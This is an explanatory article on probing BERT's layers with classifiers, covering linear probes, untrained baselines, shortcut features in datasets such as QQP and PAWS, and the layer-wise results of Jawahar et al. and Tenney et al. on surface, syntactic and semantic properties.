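# Layer-wise information in Transformer classifiers: probing for surface and abstract features

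## How a classifier is attached to one layer of BERT, and what its accuracy means

Google researchers published BERT, a neural network for processing text, in 2018. It turns every word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and then recomputes those vectors in each of a stack of identically built layers. A classifier on top of the stack uses the final vectors to decide, say, whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys over 150 studies of how the network works.

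Many of those studies use a technique called probing. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the sentence from one layer's output vectors, then measures its accuracy. This takes little compute and works at any layer, but the accuracy is hard to interpret.

### From a sentence to a vector per token

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a special token, [CLS], in front of every input, and a separator token between the two sentences if the input is a pair. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for the sentence it belongs to. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024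 numbers and 340 million parameters. The stack of layers is called the encoder, and the vectors that one layer outputs for an input are called that layer's representation. For a ten-token input, BERT-base produces twelve sets of ten vectors, one set per layer, and a researcher can use any of them.

Inside a layer, a self-attention step mixes into each token's vector a weighted combination of the vectors of all the tokens, to the left and to the right. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Neither step replaces what it receives. BERT adds the output of the step to its input and rescales the sum:

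h_new = LayerNorm(h + F(h))

Here F is the attention or feed-forward step, LayerNorm brings the numbers back to a standard scale, and the "h +" is the residual connection. Most later language models apply the normalisation elsewhere, and their update is a plain sum, h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l) (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). In BERT, content from earlier layers still reaches later ones, but the rescaling alters its proportions. A property that layer 3 computed may still be readable at layer 9, even if layers 4 to 9 did nothing to compute it.

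The [CLS] token does not represent a word, and its starting vector is the same for every input, so any information about the sentence in its later vectors has come through attention. BERT's designers chose the final [CLS] vector to represent the whole input in classification, and many layer-wise studies use the [CLS] vector of each layer in the same way. This is convenient but loses some information. Rogers and colleagues point out that the vectors of ordinary tokens also hold some sentence-level information. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) builds on this observation and tries to improve classification by pooling over tokens and layers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the [CLS] vector as a suboptimal bottleneck. If a probe on [CLS] fails to find a property, other tokens' vectors may still encode it.

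BERT is trained in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training uses unlabelled text, 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from Wikipedia. The model predicts the hidden 15% of tokens in each sequence from the context on both sides. It also predicts whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text, which is true half of the time. Fine-tuning then trains all the parameters, including the encoder's, on labelled examples of one task. During pre-training, only the next-sentence task directly trains the final [CLS] vector, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that without fine-tuning this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation. Probing results on [CLS] can therefore differ a good deal between a pre-trained and a fine-tuned BERT.

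### The attached classifier

The simplest classifier for one layer is

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is a vector from that layer, W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, b holds one number for each answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct answers. For a yes-or-no question on BERT-base this comes to 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 numbers, next to the encoder's 110 million. Such a classifier can do little more than lay a flat boundary through the space of vectors. If it succeeds, the two kinds of input already lie largely on different sides of some such boundary.

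Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used this formula on image networks and called the classifiers probes. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The error signal that trains a probe stops at the probe, so the measurement does not change the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

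Probes do better on later layers even though those layers add no information about the input. If Y is computed from X and Z from Y, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does, so the mutual information satisfies I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Alain and Bengio's explanation is that a linear probe's accuracy indicates how easily a simple classifier can extract a property, rather than how much information the layer holds. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

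In BERT, the data processing inequality applies to all the token vectors of a layer taken together. The [CLS] vector alone starts with no information about the sentence and can gain it from the other tokens in later layers. If accuracy on [CLS] rises across layers, the rise may therefore reflect both added information and information that has become easier for the classifier to extract.

### Frozen or jointly trained

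Researchers use the same formula in three quite different experiments. In the most common, they freeze the model, keeping its parameters fixed, and train a probe to predict a property they choose. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the model as f, its representation at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a function g from f_l(x) to the property z. In its example, f is a sentiment classifier and g predicts parts of speech, which the sentiment labels don't include. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) describes the same procedure as standard practice for encoder models.

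A layer-specific classifier predicts the model's own task labels. When the encoder is frozen, the classifier's accuracy shows how well those labels can be predicted from that layer's output. Alain and Bengio measured this for each layer. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is a similar method for language models. It fits one linear map per layer to match the model's final prediction rather than the true answer, so the probe is not trained to learn more than the model has learned.

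Researchers can also train the layer-specific classifier and the encoder together, on the sum of their losses. The error signal from a classifier on layer 4 then runs back through layers 1 to 4 and changes them so that the label becomes easier to read at layer 4. The classifier's accuracy then partly reflects changes that it caused itself. Some methods use this effect deliberately. Inception v3, another image network that Alain and Bengio probed, has an auxiliary classifier partway up that helps to train it. *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts a classifier on layer 4 of BERT and minimises L = L_b + L_L, the loss of the low classifier plus that of the top one, to draw misleading features into the low layer. The same paper contains a diagnostic experiment with classifiers on every layer, but it does not specify whether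 the inner losses reached the encoder. Its accuracy curves could therefore show either what the layers encode without the inner classifiers' influence or what those classifiers trained them to encode.

Early exit uses inner classifiers to save computing time. An easy input leaves the network at the first layer whose classifier is confident enough, and the remaining layers never run. Belrose and colleagues note that some early-exit methods modify the training of the model itself, so those methods belong with joint training. *DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020), one of the first early-exit methods, instead fine-tunes BERT with its top classifier alone, freezes it, and then trains the classifiers on the layers below. (The paper's introduction mentions joint fine-tuning, but its method section gives these two stages, as does *RomeBERT* (2021).) Xin, Tang and colleagues avoid joint training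 because the layers would no longer serve the top classifier alone, which generally worsens that classifier's performance. This is fairly direct evidence that joint training alters the encoder. On SST-2, a sentiment task, DeeBERT cut the running time of BERT-base by 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Later systems change the exit rule or strengthen the inner classifiers. For example, PABEE, one of the systems reviewed in *DE³-BERT* (2024), decides when to stop based on consistency across layers.

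### Surface, abstract and biased features

A surface feature is a property that a simple program could compute from the words themselves, such as a sentence's length, whether it contains a certain word, or how many words two sentences share. An abstract feature depends on structure or meaning, such as which noun is the subject or whether two questions mean the same thing. According to a popular account of BERT, low layers mainly encode surface features and high layers mainly encode abstract ones. Engineers have designed systems based on this account. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), for instance, feeds the output of a low layer to a component meant to catch superficial cues.

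Whether a feature is biased is a separate question from whether it is a surface feature. A biased feature, or shortcut, correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so no feature is biased in itself. Word overlap, for example, is a surface feature of any pair of sentences. It is also a biased feature in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of some 400,000 question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found about 1,000 QQP pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of them were paraphrases. They then built new pairs from the same questions by swapping words, and only 31.3% of these are paraphrases, so high overlap now goes with the opposite label. If the task were to find near-verbatim copies, overlap would not be a shortcut, because it would be what the label means.

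Wang and colleagues turn this into a rule for sorting QQP examples. They divide the number of shared words by the length of the longer sentence. A pair is biased if the result is above 70% and the label is "duplicate", or below 30% and the label is "non-duplicate". If the labels are reversed, the pair is anti-biased, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are anti-biased because they share all six words but differ in meaning. "Is there a tutorial on how to use Quora?" and "How do I start using Quora?" are also anti-biased because they are duplicates but share only two words out of nine.

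Abstract features can also be biased. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes the heuristic of assuming that a sentence entails every complete clause inside it. This is a shortcut, even though applying it takes some grasp of sentence structure. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail that the artist slept.

To see whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on another in which the shortcut no longer works, an out-of-distribution test set. Three such pairs recur in the work on layers:

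- MNLI asks whether one sentence entails another, and HANS tests models trained on it with sentences that reuse the same words, half of them without entailment, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates, and PAWS supplies the reshuffled pairs that Zhang and colleagues made.
- FEVER asks whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, and FEVER-Symmetric matches each claim with evidence for it and evidence against it, so that the wording of the claim predicts nothing.

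The shortcuts in the training sets are strong. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that agree with the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a BERT on FEVER claims with the evidence left out, and it still reached 61.7%, against 33.3% for always giving the commonest answer. Wang and colleagues collected these accuracies for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT:

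| Training data | Accuracy on its validation set | Out-of-distribution test | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | HANS | 62.3% |
| QQP | 91.0% | PAWS | 33.5% |
| FEVER | 85.9% | FEVER-Symmetric | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on HANS. The PAWS accuracy is worse than guessing, as expected from a model that relies on word overlap where it is misleading. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) also notes worse-than-guessing accuracy on PAWS for models trained on QQP.

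### Readable, produced, used

Suppose that a probe on layer 9 of a BERT fine-tuned on QQP predicts word overlap with high accuracy. That accuracy roughly measures how readable overlap is at layer 9, but it doesn't show that layer 9 produced the information or that the model uses it to detect duplicates. The residual connection may have carried the information up from an earlier layer, so claiming that layer 9 produced it requires at least a comparison with the layers below.

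Probe accuracy is even weaker evidence that the model uses the information. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and its success concerns f_l(x), not the model's later prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Showing use requires altering the information inside the model and checking whether the answers change. The PAWS score is not enough either, since it shows behaviour consistent with reliance on overlap but not which layer is involved. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the property may be absent or may be present in a form too complex for that probe to extract.

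Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, even as a measure of readability. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One common baseline is an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. The copy has learned nothing about language, but different words still enter it as different vectors. Its random layers scramble these differences without erasing them, so a trained classifier can often recover a good deal of information. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. If Belinkov's imagined probe scored 80 on the untrained copy, the model's training would account for only 7.8 of the 87.8 points. The other 80 would come from the input, the architecture and the probe's own learning. To isolate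 the probe's own learning, researchers use another control, selectivity, which involves training the probe on arbitrary labels.

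## Ten probing tasks on each of BERT's twelve layers

The popular account of BERT's layers goes back to *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, a 2019 conference paper by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah. They probed every layer of BERT-base for ten properties of sentences and concluded that the bottom layers capture surface features, the middle layers syntax and the top layers meaning. They also ran every probe on an untrained copy of BERT, and readers can use those results to check the conclusion.

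Jawahar and colleagues used the pre-trained, uncased BERT-base and kept its weights fixed throughout. They ran each sentence through the model and gave the probe the [CLS] vector from one layer. Ten tasks and twelve layers make 120 accuracies, plus another 120 for the untrained copy. A footnote reports similar results from preliminary tests on BERT-large.

The probes come from *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), a public toolkit for testing sentence vectors. It offers two kinds of classifier, plain softmax and a network with one hidden layer, and tunes their settings on validation data. With the hidden layer, a probe can learn curved boundaries as well as flat ones.

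### The tasks

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) built the ten tasks from book sentences of 5 to 28 words. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training the probe, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Researchers still use them. *MoLEx* (2025) ran all ten on each layer of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applied SentEval tasks to the layers of large language models.

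Two tasks test for surface features. For sentence length, the probe assigns the sentence to one of six bins, each about four words wide. For word content, it identifies which one of 1,000 fairly common words the sentence contains.

Three tasks concern syntax:

- Word-order shift: has someone swapped two neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?"
- Tree depth: how many levels of nesting does the sentence's parse tree have, from 5 to 12? Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences so that depth would not simply follow length. One of their examples runs to 22 tokens but is only 5 levels deep, because it mostly lists things ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts").
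- Top constituents: which of 20 patterns do the sentence's largest parts form? "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

The remaining five tasks count as semantic. In three, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject and the number of its object. For "Jess had never done anything this wild in her life", the answers are past, singular and singular. In the odd-word-out task, the probe detects whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with another, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". In coordination inversion, it detects whether someone has swapped two joined clauses, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

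Conneau and colleagues concede that their line between syntax and semantics is "somewhat arbitrary". They class tense and number as semantic because a model that treats words as indivisible units cannot infer them from word endings. BERT only partly fits that description because it splits rarer words into pieces. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) traced which tokens contributed most to the probes' answers and found that, for tense, endings split off as separate tokens, such as "-s" and "-ed", ranked near the top.

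The labels also contain errors, because an automatic parser supplied many of them. When one of the task designers checked 200 sentences per task, the parser was right on 84% to 88%. Mohebbi and colleagues found many singular names ending in "s" labelled as plural subjects, as in the sentence about Jess. A probe that scores near 90% on such a task has little room left to improve.

### Accuracy by layer

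The table gives the main results of Jawahar and colleagues in percent. They report the gap between the trained and untrained models' scores, and the last column subtracts that gap from the trained model's score to get the untrained model's score.

| Task | Type | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Untrained, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 | 90.9 |
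| Word content | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| Tree depth | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 | 27.8 |
| Top constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| Word-order shift | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| Subject number | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 | 63.8 |
| Object number | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 | 60.3 |
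| Odd word out | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Coordination inversion | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 | 49.5 |

The results support the part of the claim about surface features. Accuracy on both surface tasks peaks early and then falls by more than 20 points. However, word content accuracy is only 24.9% at layer 1, compared with 65.0% at layer 2. One round of attention evidently brings little information about individual words into the [CLS] vector.

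Word content also recovers slightly at the end, from 42.8% at layer 11 to 49.1% at layer 12. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) offers a possible explanation, based on a model trained, like BERT, to fill in hidden words. In its middle layers, a token's vector held less information about which word it stood for. That information returned in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the word. However, the study measured ordinary tokens, so the link to [CLS] is a guess.

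### Sentence length in a network that has learned nothing

At layer 12 the trained model scores 69.5% on sentence length, 21.4 points below the untrained copy's 90.9%. The untrained copy stays between 90.9% and 92.5% at every layer. The trained model leads it by at most 3.9 points, at layer 3, and falls behind from layer 6 onwards. BERT's well-known high score for length in its lower layers therefore comes mostly from the architecture and very little from training.

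The likely source is the position vectors that BERT adds to its input. With random weights, attention mixes all the tokens into [CLS] roughly equally, and the average of the first ten position vectors differs from the average of the first twenty. Nothing in the random layers above systematically removes that difference.

Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of basic features such as sentence length. Conneau and colleagues had seen a similar trend in older translation networks, where length became harder to predict from the sentence vectors as training went on. Both observations fit a trade-off, but neither study tested whether the complex information displaced information about length.

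The drop also doesn't show whether the [CLS] vector lost information about sentence length or whether that information only became harder to extract. Even at layer 12, the probe does far better than the 20% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Jawahar and colleagues did not probe the other tokens' vectors in this experiment.

Mohebbi and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens except [CLS] and had the probe estimate length as a number, so their accuracies are not comparable with the 69.5%. At layer 7 the probe was 70% accurate on the averaged vector and 39% on [CLS]; at layer 12 the figures were 44% and 25%. In the higher layers the separator token and the full stop, which stand at the end of the sentence, contributed most. Part of the drop in the original table is therefore specific to [CLS]. But accuracy on the averaged vector also fell, from 91% at layer 1, so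 length becomes harder to read in the upper layers generally.

The untrained copy is at chance, however, on word-order shift, odd word out and coordination inversion, so whatever the trained model achieves there comes from its training. It is also at chance on word content, where an untrained LSTM, an older type of network, reached 88.8% in Conneau and colleagues' experiments. That LSTM received ready-made word vectors, whereas Jawahar and colleagues randomised every weight in BERT, including the word vectors, so how demanding an untrained baseline is depends a good deal on which parts of the network are random. *No Training Required* (2019) also found that some random sentence encoders preserve word order well enough for a probe to detect it.

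### Syntax and meaning peak in the same layers

The three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak at layer 6, 7 or 9. The claim that semantic information is in higher layers than syntactic information rests only on the fifth semantic task, odd word out, which peaks at layer 12. Rogers and colleagues called the conclusion surprising for this reason. A statistical re-analysis in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) could separate only the surface tasks from the rest.

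Some of the peaks are very slight. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, with 89.8% in layer 6 and 89.9% in layer 11. With 10,000 test sentences, chance variation alone amounts to about 0.3 points, so the peak at layer 9 is not good evidence that tense is best encoded there. Accuracy on tree depth is nearly as flat, at 40.6% in layer 2 and 41.3% in the best layer.

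Detecting tense may not depend much on BERT's layers. Conneau and colleagues averaged the pretrained word vectors of each sentence, without a sentence encoder, and their probe reached 89.1% accuracy. Most sentences keep to one tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was the most common one in the sentence. The same averaging gave 79.8% on object number, compared with 82.2% for BERT's best layer.

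Accuracy does rise substantially on three tasks. Top constituents jumps from 71.3% at layer 4 to 81.3% at layer 5, and word-order shift rises from chance at layer 1 to 81.4% at layer 5. Coordination inversion rises a little later, from 58.1% at layer 4 to 71.1% at layer 6 and 78.7% at layer 9. This delay is probably the best hint in the table that something closer to meaning comes after syntax, and it partly holds when the probe receives a different vector. When Mohebbi and colleagues used averaged tokens, word-order shift was already at 84% in layer 3, compared with 65% for [CLS], because the swapped words' own vectors carried the signal. Coordination inversion was at only 60% in that layer and again peaked at layer 9. The layer at which word order becomes readable depends heavily on which tokens the probe receives.

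Odd word out is the only task on which the top layer does best, and it is weak evidence for a claim about meaning. BERT's 65.2% is lower than the 73.3% that Conneau and colleagues got from an untrained LSTM. They could not explain why a network with random weights did so well, and they found its errors hard to interpret, though it tended to classify acceptable sentences as altered. A rising score on this task may reflect some knowledge of which words fit together, but it may also reflect whatever the random network's probe picked up.

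The table supports dividing the properties into two groups rather than three. Length and word content are easiest to read in the lower layers, and most other properties are easiest to read from the middle layers upwards, with no clear order between syntax and meaning. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, found a compatible pattern in 68 finer-grained features, also read from [CLS]. When they grouped the features by how their scores changed across layers, the groups mixed features from different linguistic levels.

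### Agreement, phrases and trees

Jawahar and colleagues ran three further experiments. The first, on subject-verb agreement, gives better evidence that depth matters. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. They masked the verb and trained a probe on the vector at its position to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They sorted the test sentences by how many nouns between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number.

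| Intervening nouns | Average distance (subject to verb) | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40.4 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 62.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 46.4 |

Layer 8 scores only 5 points higher than layer 1 when there is no intervening noun, but 35 points higher when there is one. With intervening nouns, layer 1 scores far below the 50% that guessing would give, as one would expect if the probe relied on the nearest noun. The best layer moves only from 8 to 9 as the sentences get harder, and with four intervening nouns no layer reaches 50%. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance agreement. That seems fair for the improvement from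 the low layers to the middle ones, but the top three layers do worse than layer 9 in nearly every row.

In the second experiment, Jawahar and colleagues studied short phrases such as "to demonstrate", a verb phrase. For each of 3,000 phrases and 500 other stretches of text, they combined the vectors of the first and last token, then sorted the results into ten clusters without using the phrase types. They used normalised mutual information to score how well the clusters matched the types, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.24 at layer 5 and 0.16 at layer 8, and was 0.19 at layer 12.

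Jawahar and colleagues take this to mean that the upper layers dilute phrase information. However, clustering misses properties that account for little of the distance between vectors, while a trained probe can find them. Rogers and colleagues point to a study by Liu and others in which trained probes identified phrases best in the middle layers. The first word of a phrase also often reveals its type, and Jawahar and colleagues report no untrained baseline for this experiment.

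In their third experiment, Jawahar and colleagues tried to rebuild each layer's [CLS] vector from word vectors, each combined with a label for the word's role in the sentence, such as its position from the left or right, or its place in a parse tree. From layer 5 upwards, parse-tree roles gave the smallest error. At layer 12, the mean squared error was 0.0278 with parse trees, 0.0305 with positions from the left and 0.0340 with random trees. They took this as a sign that BERT implicitly composes sentences in a tree-like way, though Rogers and colleagues note that the differences are small.

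## Probes that combine layers: mixing weights and cumulative scores

A second source for the popular account of BERT's layers is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which compared the layers with the stages of older language software. Such software first tagged each word's part of speech, then parsed the sentence, found the names in it, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked expressions that refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues concluded that the information for these stages appears in BERT's layers in the same order. Like Jawahar and colleagues, they froze a pre-trained BERT and trained probes on it, but their probes could use several layers at once.

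### Why one layer may not be enough

Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued against relying on single-layer probes because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and higher layers may discard what lower layers held. Suppose there are three examples, A, B and C. A probe on layer 4 labels only A and B correctly, and a probe on layer 8 labels only B and C correctly. Both score two out of three, so the accuracy curve looks flat, but a probe with access to both layers could label all three correctly.

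*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) compares single-layer probes with cumulative probes, which are given all layers up to a certain point, on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. At some layers, the single-layer probe's accuracy fell while the cumulative probe's rose. Such a layer apparently makes some information easier to read and other information harder.

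The errors in part-of-speech tagging also varied by layer. All 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, tagged 85% of the test words correctly. On the other 1,720 words, lower-layer probes more often mistook verbs and adverbs for determiners (words like "the"), while upper-layer probes more often confused nouns with adjectives.

### Edge probing

The probes come from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which called the method edge probing. In each task, the probe labels one stretch of text, called a span, or a pair of spans. The researchers supply the spans, and the probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside them. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", for example, it must label the relation between "burst" and "pressure" without the vector for "caused". It can use information from "caused" only if attention has already carried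 that information into the other two vectors.

This differs from probing [CLS]. Tenney, Xia and colleagues point out that a probe on a whole-sentence vector makes it hard to tell whether the information came from the words of interest or from elsewhere in the sentence.

The probe first reduces each vector to 256 numbers. It then averages the vectors within each span, using learned weights, and passes the result to a small network with a hidden layer. That network gives each label its own probability, since some tasks allow several labels at once.

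The table lists the eight tasks, with examples mostly from the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand". The last two columns give the F1 scores that Tenney, Xia and colleagues measured on BERT-large, first for a probe on the word-piece vectors that enter the encoder and then for a probe on a mixture of all layers. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

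| Task | Example spans | Label | Word vectors only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | brand | noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | is a global brand | verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | Atmosphere; fun (in "Atmosphere is always fun") | subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | Disney | organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | pushed; Mary (in "Mary pushed John") | agent | 76.5 | 92.3 |
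| Coreference | Disney; it | same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | pushed; Mary | aware of the action, among others | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | burst; pressure | cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Semantic proto-roles break a role such as "agent" into separate properties, like whether the participant is aware of the action or changes state. BERT's layers add least on entities, at 4.7 points, and proto-roles, at 6.2 points. For entities, a probe given only the word "Disney" can already predict that it names an organisation.

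### Mixing weights

To combine layers, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used a formula from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, an older recurrent language model. The probe receives, for each token i, a weighted sum of that token's vectors from all layers:

h_i = γ Σ s_l h_(i,l), with s = softmax(a)

The sum runs from layer 0 (the word-piece vectors) to the top layer L. Training adjusts one number a_l per layer along with the rest of the probe, and softmax turns these numbers into the weights s_l. The number γ rescales the whole sum.

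Tenney, Xia and colleagues found that probing BERT-large worked better with a mixture of all layers than with the top layer joined to the word vectors. The mixture averaged 87.3 F1 across their tasks, compared with 84.2 for the top layer and word vectors. On constituents, the difference was nearly 7 points. They attributed the improvement to useful information in the intermediate layers.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick also read the learned weights as a measurement. They took a high weight as evidence that a layer holds more information about the task, and summarised the weights by their centre of gravity:

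E_s = Σ l · s_l

For four layers, numbered 0 to 3, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the centre of gravity is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9. If all 25 weights of BERT-large are equal, the centre is 12. A centre near 12 can therefore mean that the probe relies on the middle layers or that it weights all layers about equally. To distinguish these cases, Tenney, Das and Pavlick also measured how far the weights were from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all the weights are equal.

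A weight also depends on the length of the vectors it multiplies. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, it contributes a tenth as much to the sum at equal weights, and the probe may raise its weight just to compensate. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in XLNet, a relative of BERT whose layer 0 has much shorter vectors than its other layers. An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues argue that vector length may explain that result. BERT's vectors have similar lengths across layers, so its weights are safer to compare, though even small differences could matter. Normalising the vectors before mixing reduces the problem, and the ELMo paper had reported that this sometimes helped.

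Researchers still use learned mixtures of layers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares single-layer probes with probes on a mixture of all layers in LLaMA 3 models.

### Cumulative scores

To find how many layers a correct answer requires, which mixing weights don't show, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained a series of probes for each task. Probe P_0 gets only the word-piece vectors, P_1 gets a mixture of layers 0 and 1, P_2 gets a mixture of layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top layer. For BERT-large, this takes 25 probes per task, or 200 for the eight tasks. Each added layer gives the probe only one more weight to learn, so a higher score is unlikely to come from the probe being larger.

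The gain from layer l is the difference between neighbouring scores, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

Δ_l = Score(P_l) − Score(P_(l−1))

E_Δ = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

Both sums start at layer 1. Suppose the probes that use layers up to 0, 1, 2 and 3 have F1 scores of 70, 80, 88 and 90. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, and the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 32/20 = 1.6. The 70 points that come from the words alone are not included in the calculation.

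If the scores were 70, 88, 88 and 90 instead, the expected layer would fall to 24/20 = 1.2, although the last 2 points would still need layer 3. A low expected layer means that most of the improvement comes early, but some examples may still need much deeper layers. The expected layer can also be high without any important late layer, since equal gains from all 24 layers of BERT-large would give 12.5.

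In principle a gain should never be negative, because a probe can give the new layer almost no weight. However, De Vries and colleagues found some negative gains in the upper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes had overfitted their training data. The mixing weights come from the probe's training examples, while the cumulative scores come from examples held back for evaluation.

### The order of the tasks in BERT-large

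Averaged over many examples, both of Tenney, Das and Pavlick's measures put the tasks in the same order as the older software: parts of speech, then constituents and dependencies, then semantic roles, then coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Layer 12 of BERT-large therefore corresponds more closely to layer 6 of BERT-base than to layer 12.

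Entities fit the sequence less well. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but the first layer is enough to classify many of them, which lowers their expected layer. Small gains continue into the higher layers, perhaps from finer distinctions, such as between a city and an organisation.

Relations and proto-roles, arguably the most semantic of the eight tasks, have no clear place in the order. Their mixing weights were close to uniform, and their cumulative scores kept rising through nearly all the layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open whether BERT has trouble representing these properties or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise. Either way, the evidence that meaning comes after syntax rests mainly on semantic roles and coreference. Semantic roles are a weak test of this because their labels came from PropBank. In *A Matter of Framing*,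 Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) describe PropBank as the role-labelling scheme most closely tied to syntax. They also found that the choice of scheme can change the results of layer probing.

Recent work supports a narrower ordering within syntax. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) used cumulative mixtures to recover the links between words in a parse tree. In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases such as "a major stir" had a lower expected layer than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. The probes' overall accuracy levelled off around the middle layers and stayed level, whereas in earlier single-layer studies it fell afterwards. Someya and colleagues attribute this difference to the mixture, which keeps the lower layers available to the probe.

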